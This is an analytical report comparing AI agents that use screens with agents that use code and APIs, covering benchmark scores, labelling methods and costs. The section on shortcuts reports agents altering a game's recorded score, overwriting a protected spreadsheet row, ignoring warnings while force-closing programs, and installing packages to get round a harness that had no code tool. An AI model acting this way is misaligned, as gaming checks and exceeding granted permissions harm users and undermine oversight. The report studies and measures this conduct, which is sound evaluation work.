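| Model | MCP tools | Web browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

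For three of the four models, the pass rates of the browser and terminal agents were within about a point of each other. The margin of error on each difference is between four and five points, so neither route was measurably better for these models. Gemini's pass rate was 8.6 points higher with the terminal than with the browser, which is more than the margin of error. The researchers also repeated two of the twelve combinations of model and product three times for each type of agent, and the pass rates had standard deviations of about two points or less.

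The weak results in the first column might suggest that calling functions works badly. The actual problem was which functions the agents had. ServiceNow's MCP server offered no way to order an item from the company catalogue or read a chart, among other things, and these omissions put 210 of the 330 tasks out of reach. Roughly,

success rate = coverage × success rate on covered tasks.

On ServiceNow, the tool-use agent with Sonnet 4.6 had tools covering 36% of tasks (120 of 330) and passed 24% of those. Multiplying these rates gives about 9%, close to its actual score of 11.5%. The difference comes from about nine passes on tasks that the researchers had classed as infeasible. The low pass rate was as damaging as the low coverage, since an agent that passed 24% of tasks would have been far behind the browser agent even with a tool for every type of task. The tools were too rigid. A function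 for reporting an incident might accept only a handful of details when the underlying API accepts dozens, and the agent was stuck if the task required one of the missing details.

Bechard and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the whole list with a single tool that could send any request to the product's API. With this tool, Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.5% of the 729 tasks, up from 32.9% with the long list, and Opus 4.6 passed 79.2%. Flexible access to the API was enough to match the browser, even though the agent had no terminal and nowhere to save files. The number of tools a product has is also a poor guide to what an agent can do with them, since the agents given lists of tools came closest to the agents they were compared with on ERPNext, which had only seven tools.

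Two agents can have similar totals but succeed on many different tasks. With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Together they solved 294 of 330, or 89%, against about 73% for each alone. Some of that disagreement must be luck, because a second attempt by the same agent would also pass some tasks that the first had failed, but part of it is systematic. In one group of ten tasks, an administrator's agent had to act as another user. The terminal agent sent what appeared to be the right request and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed, because ServiceNow tracks the switch through browser cookies. On average, the web agents passed 95% of these attempts and the terminal agents none. The terminal agents did better at filling in long forms, passing 89% against the web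 agents' 67%.

The researchers found statistically significant differences in seven of 18 task categories, with the terminal ahead in four and the browser in three. With 18 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result. In the categories where the terminal did better, the agent typically had to combine several fields or linked records. The browser did better where a single click completed the task or the page already displayed a figure that the terminal agent had to calculate.

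A hybrid agent, which has both a terminal and a browser, could in principle use the better one each time. With Sonnet 4.6, the hybrid agent gained nothing, passing 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks. With Opus 4.6, it passed 83.0%, compared with 79.1% for the terminal and 77.6% for the browser. The stronger model seems to have made better use of the choice, although the margin is modest and comes from one model and one product.

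These tasks are fairly simple, and most need only a few API calls and involve one product. The checks confirm that the requested change exists, but not that the agent changed nothing else. A month-end close across three systems might reveal differences between the routes that these tests can't detect.

### Is it enough to offer the same functions?

The repaired skills and the single API tool both suggest that programmatic agents fall behind mainly because they lack functions that the screen has. If so, the gap should close when both routes offer the same functions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested something close to this in November in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, a study of embodied AI, which concerns agents that perceive and act in physical spaces. Their agent explored simulated or recorded scenes through ordinary-looking software, with buttons for moving, turning and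 selecting objects. For four tasks, they also offered the same operations as a text API and kept the model and task inputs the same.

| Task | Measure | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following written directions through a 3D scene | Attempts ending within three metres of the target | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by asking a guide questions | Attempts reaching the destination | 67.4 | 63.4 |
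| Marking an object's usable part, such as a drawer handle, in a 3D scan | Average precision at 50% overlap | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Tracking described objects through a video | Combined accuracy score | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The success rates in all four pairs are within four points of each other, and each route is ahead twice. How strongly this shows that the routes are equally successful depends on the number of attempts. For the second task, 100 attempts on each route would leave a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and reducing it to four would take more than 1,000 on each. If the samples were small, the real gap could still be large enough to matter to users.

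The tasks also make a tie unusually likely. The agent has to interpret images on either route, for example to find a drawer handle in a scan. With a spreadsheet, by contrast, an API returns the exact contents of each cell, while a screen agent has to read them from an image and scroll to see the rest. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also designed both interfaces with the agent in mind, which is not true of most accounting software.

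Aggarwal and Welleck's own earlier paper for the ICLR machine-learning conference, *Programming with Pixels* (2026), is the best evidence that matching functions is insufficient. It tested agents on software engineering in the code editor VSCode, using about 5,400 problems in 15 groups, from fixing bugs to building a web page from a picture. Agents that worked only through the screen scored 22.9% on average. The same agents scored 50.7% when they also had two text APIs, one for editing files and one for running shell commands.

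A person using VSCode can edit any file and run any command through its graphical interface, so the APIs made almost nothing newly possible, yet the score more than doubled. The researchers attributed the screen agents' poor results to trouble locating things on the screen and not using many of the editor's features. The agents with APIs could still ask for a screenshot, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding APIs and is weaker evidence about replacing the screen. It also concerns programming, where models have had the most practice with text commands.

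The ServiceNow team's tests with weaker models show a similar gap outside programming. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, passed 46.1% of the 729 business tasks from the terminal and 25.0% in the browser. Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, passed 54.5% from the terminal and 34.8% in the browser. These were the same products and tasks on which Claude and GPT-5.4 had tied.

So the gap closes when both routes offer the necessary functions and the model is also about equally good at using them. Weak models have so far been worse at screens than at text commands, which gives programmatic operation an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In ordinary business software, strong models are similar enough in skill on both routes that missing functions probably matter more. This varies between developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a leading model in early 2026 but still did clearly better from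 the terminal across the three products as a whole.

Older evidence fits this account. According to Bechard and colleagues, *Beyond Browsing*, a 2024 study using the web benchmark from which the GitLab tasks derive, found that agents with APIs beat agents that could only browse, and that agents with both did best. In the ServiceNow team's 2026 tests, the browser agent beat the terminal agent on GitLab with all four leading models, by about 2 to 10 points. The two studies used different harnesses and checks, so comparing their results doesn't give a rate of progress. In the embodied-AI paper, Aggarwal and Welleck describe the gap in their programming benchmark as narrowing from one generation of Claude to the next. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, as showing that the strongest agents now do at least as well through the screen as through APIs. They give no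 figures for it and are arguing for screen agents in that passage, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with published results.

### What a tie would mean for the forecast

The shift to code and APIs could continue even if screen agents come to succeed as often as programmatic ones. People would then choose on other grounds, some of which strongly favour code and APIs. With Sonnet 4.6, the browser and the terminal passed the same share of the business tasks, but the browser cost almost six times as much. A company that had both routes available and knew this would be very unlikely to choose the browser for routine work.

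The argument is stronger for software that has no usable API. While screen agents were unreliable, customers might have pressed the maker of a payroll program to give agents another way to use it. If agents can run payroll by clicking, and succeed as often as they would with an API, that pressure weakens. Equal success could therefore leave code and APIs dominant where they already exist but slow their spread to other software, which would look like a lasting mix of the two routes.

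A tie also doesn't show how much work each route will do. Suppose an office has 100 tasks, all of them possible on screen and 60 of them possible through an API, and agents succeed 90% of the time on either route. If the office uses the API whenever it can, the API will account for 60% of completed tasks. In an office where only 30 of the tasks have an API, the share will be 30%. A matched benchmark would show the same tie for both offices, because it includes only tasks that both routes can attempt. The published tests filter out a lot this way. Wei and colleagues set aside 19 of their 33 applications before comparing the routes.

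The significance of a tie also depends on how often the agents succeed. Both agents failed a quarter of the time in the business tests. At that rate, somebody has to check the work, so the route that leaves clearer records or makes mistakes easier to undo has an advantage that pass rates don't measure. If both agents pass nearly every task, the tasks may just have become too easy to show a difference between them.

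Most of this evidence favours NO on the earlier question of whether the best programmatic agent will lead the best screen agent by at least ten points at the end of 2027. In the tests on office and desktop software that used leading models and no repaired skills, the programmatic route never led by ten points for any model on the full set of tasks. Gemini came closest, with a lead of 8.6 points. The choice of benchmark could easily reverse that forecast. On the phone tasks that involved ranking or filtering many items, the command-line agents led by roughly 40 to 50 points. Stronger models explain some of that lead, but a script is also better suited to going through 200 records than a series of screenshots. None of the office and desktop comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or a later model, so the first thing to look for is a rerun of the same tasks, with scripting allowed and one current model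 on both routes.

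## Recording which route agents take when both are open

Tests that restrict an agent to one route show what it can achieve by that route. An agent that succeeds equally often by clicking and by writing code may still choose one much more often when both are open, and that affects how much work agents will do by each route. To measure how often it chooses each, a forecaster has to go through the agent's log, which records each action and its result, and label what the agent did.

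### From a log to a share

In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to claim back the costs of a conference trip, using a policy document, a mailbox, a bank account and an earlier claim. One attempt took 493 steps. The table labels six of those steps according to the earlier rulings.

| Step | What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took a screenshot | Neither |
| 9 | Scrolled through the policy to find account codes | Neither |
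| 102 | Opened a hotel receipt in the mailbox | Neither |
| 274 | Ran a Python script in a terminal to create three attachments | Programmatic |
| 290 | Filled in the top of the expense form | Screen |
| 492 | Submitted the claim | Screen |

Steps 1, 9 and 102 didn't change the claim, so they count as neither screen-based nor programmatic. Scrolling uses the screen, but here it only helped the agent read. Long tasks involve so much reading that it needs a separate tally of whether the agent read from the screen or got the information through code or files. One of the three steps that changed the claim was programmatic, so the attempt as a whole was mixed.

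Before labelling anything, the forecaster should split batched steps into individual actions, because one step can include both a click and a typed command.

The labelling rules should be written down, and the labellers should practise on a few logs that won't count. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit of failed attempts, set aside eight logs for practice, and the rest of its procedure is also worth copying. Two language models from different companies independently labelled the other 150 attempts. They disagreed on 74, either about whether the agent had really failed or about why. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 and a sample of 30 on which the models had agreed. Labellers could also answer "unclear", which was the final label for five attempts. It is usually easier to tell which route an action took than why an attempt failed, so a study of routes should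 produce fewer disagreements. A forecaster who uses one model's labels should still have people check a sample.

Two people should label that sample independently, and their raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose they label the same 200 actions and agree on 180, or 90%. Each marks 150 actions as screen, 30 as programmatic and 20 as neither. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 59.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

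(0.90 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) ≈ 0.75.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If most of the disagreements are about one kind of action, such as running JavaScript in a page, the rule for labelling it probably needs rewriting. The labellers should then test the new rule on fresh logs.

The sample should consist of whole attempts across different applications. Actions within one attempt tend to be similar, so 2,000 actions from ten attempts are much weaker evidence than 2,000 independent actions would be. The published result should include its denominator, for example: "Agents made 31% of changes (412 of 1,329) through programmatic operation in 40 attempts, excluding actions labelled neither or unclear."

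The sample should also include failed attempts, partly because benchmarks sometimes record failures wrongly. The same audit found that 10 of 57 recorded failures on the original OSWorld (17.5%) were wrong. In eight, the checker rejected a valid solution, and in the other two, the task was broken. Benchmarks may be especially likely to wrongly fail agents that take a route the designers didn't expect, so counting only recorded successes could understate how often agents choose such routes.

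Some benchmarks publish a simpler measure of which route agents choose. OSWorld-MCP, which adds MCP tools to the original OSWorld, reports a tool-invocation rate beside each agent's accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the rate was 30.0% with a limit of 15 steps and 36.6% with a limit of 50, so a rate measured under one step limit may not hold under another.

### What agents did on OSWorld 2.0

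XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 long tasks use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites hosted by the researchers, including imitations of webmail, banking and team chat. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, but it receives a partial score for the ones it passes.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Approximate cost per task |
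|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

The first three models could send several actions at once in these runs, while the other two sent one at a time.

The earlier figure, that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its "budget" on programmatic work, comes from an analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* of how the agents worked. In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on programmatic work and about the same on screen work. These percentages are probably shares of tasks, rather than of tokens or actions as "budget" suggests, because under the labelling instructions each whole attempt is assigned one main way of working.

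The paper's appendix gives the counts behind the analysis, and they differ from the figures in the main text.

| Main way of working | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, API or files | 71.3% | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| Screen | 4.6% | 26.9% | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| Both | 20.4% | 47.2% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Repeated retries without a settled method | 2.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 42.6% |

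The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may come from two rounds of labelling. Both versions show GPT-5.5 as mainly programmatic. The appendix suggests that Opus 4.7 usually combines the two routes within a task, rather than using each for an equal share of tasks. The appendix is the better source for a forecast because it gives counts and definitions.

The answer also depends heavily on what counts as using the programmatic route. The labellers separately marked every attempt in which an agent made meaningful use of code, APIs or files, even if it mostly worked some other way. By that rule, Opus 4.7 used the programmatic route in 75.9% of attempts, compared with 13.9% when only the main way of working counts. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 95.4% and 71.3%. Neither rule answers the earlier question of whether agents make every change programmatically in more than half of tasks, because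 an agent can work mainly by code and still press the last button on screen.

These results are evidence against a simple return to clicking. XLANG Lab built the benchmark around graphical interfaces, yet none of the four models worked mainly through the screen in more than 27% of attempts. The results don't show which of the other two outcomes is more likely. GPT-5.5's behavior was consistent with code and APIs taking over, while both Claude models mostly mixed the routes. A forecast about agents in general therefore depends partly on which company's agents people use.

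The difference could come from the models' training or from the harness. GPT-5.5, unlike the Claude models, controlled the mouse through Python code, which might have encouraged it to write scripts. But MiniMax M3 also wrote its actions in Python, yet it worked mainly by code in only 13% of attempts, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

The paper also reports that models that wavered between styles failed outright more often. MiniMax M3 wavered most and scored zero on 45% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. The appendix again gives different numbers. Its counts of successes and partial successes imply outright failure on about 41% of tasks for MiniMax M3, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Opus 4.7. By that count, Opus 4.7 failed outright least often, even though it got stuck in retries more often than GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6. MiniMax M3 is also much the weakest of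 the four models, so failing may have led it to change methods rather than the reverse.

The researchers treat these patterns as descriptive because they ran each model once and can't separate its style from its ability. Even if the labels are perfect, a share of 71.3% measured on 108 tasks has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. The labels add some uncertainty too. GPT-5.5 assigned them from written reports of each attempt, including its own attempts. People then verified the labels, but the paper gives no rate of agreement. Some labels also seem inconsistent. GPT-5.5 received the label for combining screen and code in 47 attempts but the one for human-style screen use in only 29. Perhaps "human-style" was meant narrowly, but a second labeller might have read it differently.

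### Newer models, with scores but no shares

Scores on these long tasks have since risen quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares partial scores on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark.

| Model | Partial score, OSWorld 2.1 offline |
|---|---|
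| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

The difference between June's 54.8% and 89.3% is not a reliable measure of progress, because changes to the test or its settings can be mistaken for a new generation of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, which work without internet access, and about seven points higher on version 2.1.

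Partial scores also overstate how close the agents come to finishing their tasks. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 and a completion rate of 41.7%. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. Steel.dev also lists Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2%, the best of three runs on the offline tasks.

The nearest comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in which agents may use the screen, a shell, files and APIs. Snorkel AI reports pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 1.1. Despite their similar scores, the two agents could still work in very different ways, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did in June.

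These scores don't include counts of how often the agents clicked or wrote code, so they can't be used to update the shares from June. Someone would have to run the newer models and label the logs. A full run of the 108 tasks with GPT-5.5 cost about $2,750, so three runs of a similarly priced model would cost just over $8,000, excluding labelling. XLANG Lab has released its agents' logs from June, which labellers could use to practise and to establish a baseline.

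### When a higher score doesn't mean better clicking

A rising score on a "computer use" benchmark may partly reflect better use of code, though people often treat it as evidence that agents are getting better at operating screens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, examined all 361 tasks in the original OSWorld and found that about 15% need only a terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts, for example when filling every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it.

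Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks in every group. If its pass rate then reaches 90% on the 45% of tasks that it can do wholly or largely by script, and its clicking doesn't improve, its overall score rises to 73.5% (0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 60). Someone who saw only the total could easily conclude that the agent had become much better at using a mouse.

Taking away an agent's code tool doesn't always stop it from using code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code. The benchmark checks only the final state of the machine, so tasks completed this way get full credit.

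The tasks also changed in July 2025, when a major revision called OSWorld-Verified altered most of the instructions and checkers. The maintainers later changed about another 10% of the instructions. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even if the models have not improved. About a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, and changes to those sites can make the tasks harder or easier at any time. About a tenth contain serious errors. Many instructions are somewhat ambiguous, so scores partly measure how well a model guesses what the person meant.

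Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' verified results, marks whether each agent had coding actions available. On 7 August 2026, the best agent with coding actions, the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%, and the best without them, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0%. A year earlier, the best scores were 60.8% with coding actions and 56.0% without. Both rose by about 30 points, so the gap barely changed.

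The coding column can't show how much coding actions helped. Several teams built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and ran each with a limit of 100 steps. One agent without coding actions scored 67.1%, while three with them scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3%. The teams' harnesses also differed in many other ways, any of which could explain the differences in score.

Epoch AI's finding gives more reason to doubt changes in the score than its current level. If Claude Fable 5 passed every task that an agent can do wholly or largely by script, those tasks would account for about 45 of its 86 points. The other 41 would have to come from the remaining 55% of tasks, so it must have passed at least about three-quarters of those. This estimate is rough because the tasks have changed since the review and some have faulty checkers. But Fable 5 could hardly have reached 86% without being fairly good at using a screen.

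In tests on other operating systems, agents still do worse than people at operating screens on macOS and iOS. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, giving them screenshots and having them act through clicks, keystrokes and touch gestures. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all beat people on Linux, but the best result was about 26 points below the human rate on macOS and about 34 points below it on iOS.

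Agents may have had an advantage on Linux besides better clicking, because an agent with a keyboard can often open a terminal and type commands. Shen and colleagues judge success by the final state alone, so a task completed this way would still count. Agents don't have this option on an iPhone. Familiarity with Linux, which OSWorld also runs on, could explain the pattern too. Logs labelled by route would help separate the two explanations.

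### Is skipping the interface a workaround or the sensible choice?

Steelman Labs, a company developing technology for fast, human-like screen control, argues that agents bypass graphical interfaces because they can't use them well. People fill in forms almost without thinking, whereas working out how a website operates internally, or writing a program to replace a few clicks, is harder and takes a lot of computing. These workarounds can also have side effects, because the software's makers didn't expect anyone to use it that way. The company calls larger models and more tokens a dead end and proposes a separate component to handle the clicking. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that test reaction time and motor control, on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models succeed far less often.

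Steelman Labs acknowledges the opposing view that an agent has no reason to click through an interface when one API call will do. This argument is stronger when the software has a documented API or an open file format, because the agent then has nothing to reverse-engineer. In the earlier tests on business software, terminal agents with most of the leading models succeeded about as often as browser agents and usually cost much less.

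The token counts in *OSWorld 2.0* are also evidence against the claim that avoiding the screen is wasteful. GPT-5.5, the most programmatic of the models, produced about 37,000 output tokens per task, while Opus 4.7 produced about 150,000 for almost the same partial score. With a limit of 150 steps, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a partial score of 46.7% and Opus 4.7 only 20.3%, but the limit favoured GPT-5.5 because it could send several actions per step and Opus 4.7 could not. Opus 4.7 also completed more tasks when it had 500 steps and could send several actions at once, so GPT-5.5's approach used fewer tokens but wasn't the best way to complete tasks in full.

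Steelman Labs also writes that agents bypassed most OSWorld 2.0 tasks instead of solving them as intended. This is nearly true of GPT-5.5 if any task done mainly by code counts as a bypass. XLANG Lab's safety review used a narrower definition, counting attempts in which agents went around the visible interface by means such as forcing programs to close or changing an application's internal data. Even an agent that does much of its work on screen can take these unwelcome shortcuts. The review found them in 72 of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, or 33%. Opus 4.7 had more such attempts (45) than GPT-5.5 (27), mainly because it changed system settings more often.

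The two sides make different predictions. If agents write code mainly because they are bad at clicking, the programmatic share should fall as their screen skills improve, and the shift to code and APIs could stall. If they write code because it takes less work, the share should hold steady or rise. Screen skills have improved a lot since GPT-5.5. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right target in dense professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone labelled GPT-6 Astra's logs on the June tasks and found a programmatic share far below 71%, that would support Steelman Labs.

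Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on what the user wanted. If someone asks for a train ticket and the site permits automated requests, an agent that books the right seat without opening the page has done the job. If someone asks an agent to test the booking page, or to play a game, using the interface is the task. One OSWorld 2.0 task required a playable score in a browser game, and Opus 4.7 tried to change the recorded score directly.

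A shortcut can also produce something that looks right but is of little use. In a presentation task that required editable animated objects, GPT-5.5 supplied a series of pictures. In another task, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Some shortcuts are wrong even when the result is correct, because the agent ignores a warning or goes beyond the access it was given. One agent repeatedly forced an office program to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

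Labellers should still mark these actions as programmatic, since that is how the agent worked, but add a separate flag for any that broke the task's intent or exceeded the agent's permissions. Flagged attempts shouldn't count as completed work, even if the benchmark's checker accepted them. The flag matters for the forecast because companies are trying to train this behaviour away. On OpenAI's internal test of unsafe computer use, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

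Removing such shortcuts could considerably reduce the share of attempts done mainly by code. GPT-5.5 worked mainly by code in 77 of its 108 attempts (71%) and bypassed the visible interface in 27. If all 27 were among the 77, and a model that avoided the shortcuts did those tasks on screen, the share would fall to 46%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because some of the 27 may have been mainly screen work and a careful agent could often use a permitted API instead.

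## Comparing the cost and speed of the two routes

In the ServiceNow team's tests of business software, a browser agent's model fees were about two to eight times those of a terminal agent running the same model. But those fees exclude any earlier spending to make the API usable. A company thinking of replacing a screen agent has to weigh that spending against the saving on each run, which shrinks as screen agents get cheaper.

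### Where a screen agent's time and money go

Most of a screen agent's time is spent on calls to the model. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two leading open-source agents of the day, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. Model calls for planning and checking took about 87% of the time for Agent S2 and 97% for GTA1. Taking screenshots and performing the clicks took less than 4% for either agent.

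The calls also got slower as a task went on, because each prompt included the screenshots and notes from every earlier step. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If each step adds one unit to the history, the model reads 210 units over a 20-step task but 820 over a 40-step task, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the reading. Providers now charge much less for text that the model has recently read, which reduces the cost of this rereading. The growing history still matters for long jobs, and tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original.

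Misclicks can be expensive. In one task, GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine. The planning model output the correct step, opening the list of search engines, but a second model, which supplied the coordinates, kept placing the click near the browser's tabs. The agent repeated the mistake for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47, compared with an average of $2.43 for a whole task.

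The same paper reports that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those figures come from dividing an agent's success rate by an efficiency score that also penalises long failed runs, so they probably overstate the extra steps in successful runs.

### What somebody has to build first

An API agent avoids most of these costs, but only after somebody has built and tested its tools. Reflex's *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown* lists the work for one internal application: define each tool and its inputs, write functions that repeat the application's existing logic, handle logins and permissions separately, and test everything independently of the screen interface. Somebody must also update the tools when the application changes. A large company may have 100 such applications.

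How much this costs depends heavily on how the software was written. If the code behind the screen is well separated from the screen, a developer may only have to expose existing functions. But in an old payroll program, the overtime rules might be mixed in with the code for the form that displays them, and separating the two would take more work. The number of users matters too. A software maker can spread the cost of one connector over thousands of customers, while a company that built its own stock system has to pay the full cost itself.

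### The 45-times comparison

In May 2026, Palash Awasthi of Reflex published a much-discussed estimate of the gap between the two routes, *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*. Reflex makes a web application framework, and its enterprise product includes a plugin that generates API endpoints from an application's buttons and forms. The company therefore had a direct commercial interest in the result, and the post promotes the plugin.

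The test used the admin panel of an imitation shop with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. The agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of his pending reviews and mark his latest open order as delivered. Claude Sonnet 4 did the task both ways.

| Average per run | Screen agent (3 runs) | API agent (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 53 | 8 |
| Time | 1,003 seconds | 19.7 seconds |
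| Uncached input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 |
| Cached input tokens | 529,176 | None reported |
| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 |

The "45" is the ratio of uncached input tokens rather than cost. The project's own notes, Reflex's *Browser agent vs API agent benchmark*, show that the screen agent read almost as many tokens again from a cache. Including those, it read about 89 times as many tokens as the API agent. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses prices for another Claude model at which a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached input token, and an output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token. At the same relative prices, the screen agent cost about 47 times as much as the API agent, so 45 is close to the cost ratio for this task.

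Three screen runs are too few to give a reliable average. The longest used 751,000 uncached input tokens and the shortest 407,000. The post also gives a time range of 749 to 1,257 seconds, but those numbers are one standard deviation below and above the average. The project's notes give the actual range as 853 to 1,296 seconds.

The screen agent also needed more detailed instructions than the API agent. Given the same short instructions, it accepted one of the four reviews and stopped, because the others were further down the page. Awasthi then wrote it a 14-step guide to the menus and forms. He says the model wasn't at fault for the original failure, because nothing indicated that the page continued. In the Hacker News discussion of palashawas's post, *Computer Use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs*, a commenter replied that the model was at fault, because the agent should have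 known to scroll. The commenter has a good case, since Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and current models, which score above 90% on OSWorld tasks, seem unlikely to miss reviews often for that reason.

The API side also had help, since a person wrote the roughly 30 lines that turned the plugin's generated endpoints into convenient tools such as "update order". Another commenter in the same Hacker News discussion disputed the premise that an API is a separate engineering project, at least where the developers designed the server thoughtfully. That objection weakens the case for Reflex's plugin but strengthens the case for APIs.

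The test's most serious limitation, which Reflex acknowledges, is that it covers only one task in one application. The ServiceNow team's ratio of between two and eight comes from 729 tasks and newer models, so it is a much better starting point for a forecast. The 45-times figure is more useful as evidence that the gap can be very large when an agent has to page through lists that an API would return in one reply.

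### Faster and cheaper screen agents

Newer agents have already reduced the number of steps a task takes, contrary to Awasthi's argument that the interface sets this number and better models will only make each step cheaper. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured the speed and cost of dozens of agent configurations on identical virtual machines. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra completed an OSWorld task in an average of 5.9 batches of actions. At its highest setting, it took 127 seconds per task when it could send several actions at once and 183 seconds when it could send only one. It scored 91.6% in both cases.

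Abhyankar and colleagues found in 2025 that a typical spreadsheet task needed about 13 separate actions, but a person could do them from only four or five different views of the screen. Code can fit even more actions into each view, because a mouse-controlling program of the kind OpenAI recommends can use a loop to repeat an action down a whole list. Most agents have looked at the screen far more often than the interface requires.

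Prices have fallen even faster. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best OSWorld score in about the same time, but cost $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. GTA1 averaged $2.43 per task in 2025, about 22 times as much as Gemini, although the two studies used different selections of tasks. Longer tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, are still expensive. GPT-6 Astra took about 15 minutes and cost $7.39 per task on that benchmark, with an average score of 75.0%, including partial credit.

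*Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, groups possible savings into more efficient observation, more efficient memory, fewer or more recoverable actions, and less overhead from planning and running the system. Reducing time or expense in one area can increase it in another. An agent usually waits two or three seconds between acting and seeing the result. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut that wait to milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra's average task time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. The faster system sometimes took a screenshot before the program had reacted. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another nearly six seconds later.

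Reducing reasoning can also make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium, because it made many more useless moves at the low setting.

Another approach is to use a small model for routine steps and call a large one only when the small one seems stuck or reaches a point worth checking. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* tested this on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone cost $0.88 per task and succeeded 58.1% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model doing most of the steps, the cost fell to $0.22 and the success rate to 55.4%. A company that retried every failure would pay about $1.52 per success with Claude alone and $0.40 with the two models combined.

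### How many runs pay for a connector

The saving from an API depends on the cost of a success, since a cheap attempt that usually fails is no bargain. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so each success costs *c*/*p*. The number of successful runs needed to recover the cost of building a connector is therefore

break-even runs = build cost / (screen cost per success − API cost per success).

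In an invented example, a screen attempt costs $0.60 and succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs $0.75. An API attempt costs $0.05 and succeeds 90% of the time, so each success costs about $0.056. The API therefore saves about $0.694 per success, and a connector that cost $200 to build pays for itself after 288 successes, while one that cost $20 does so after 29.

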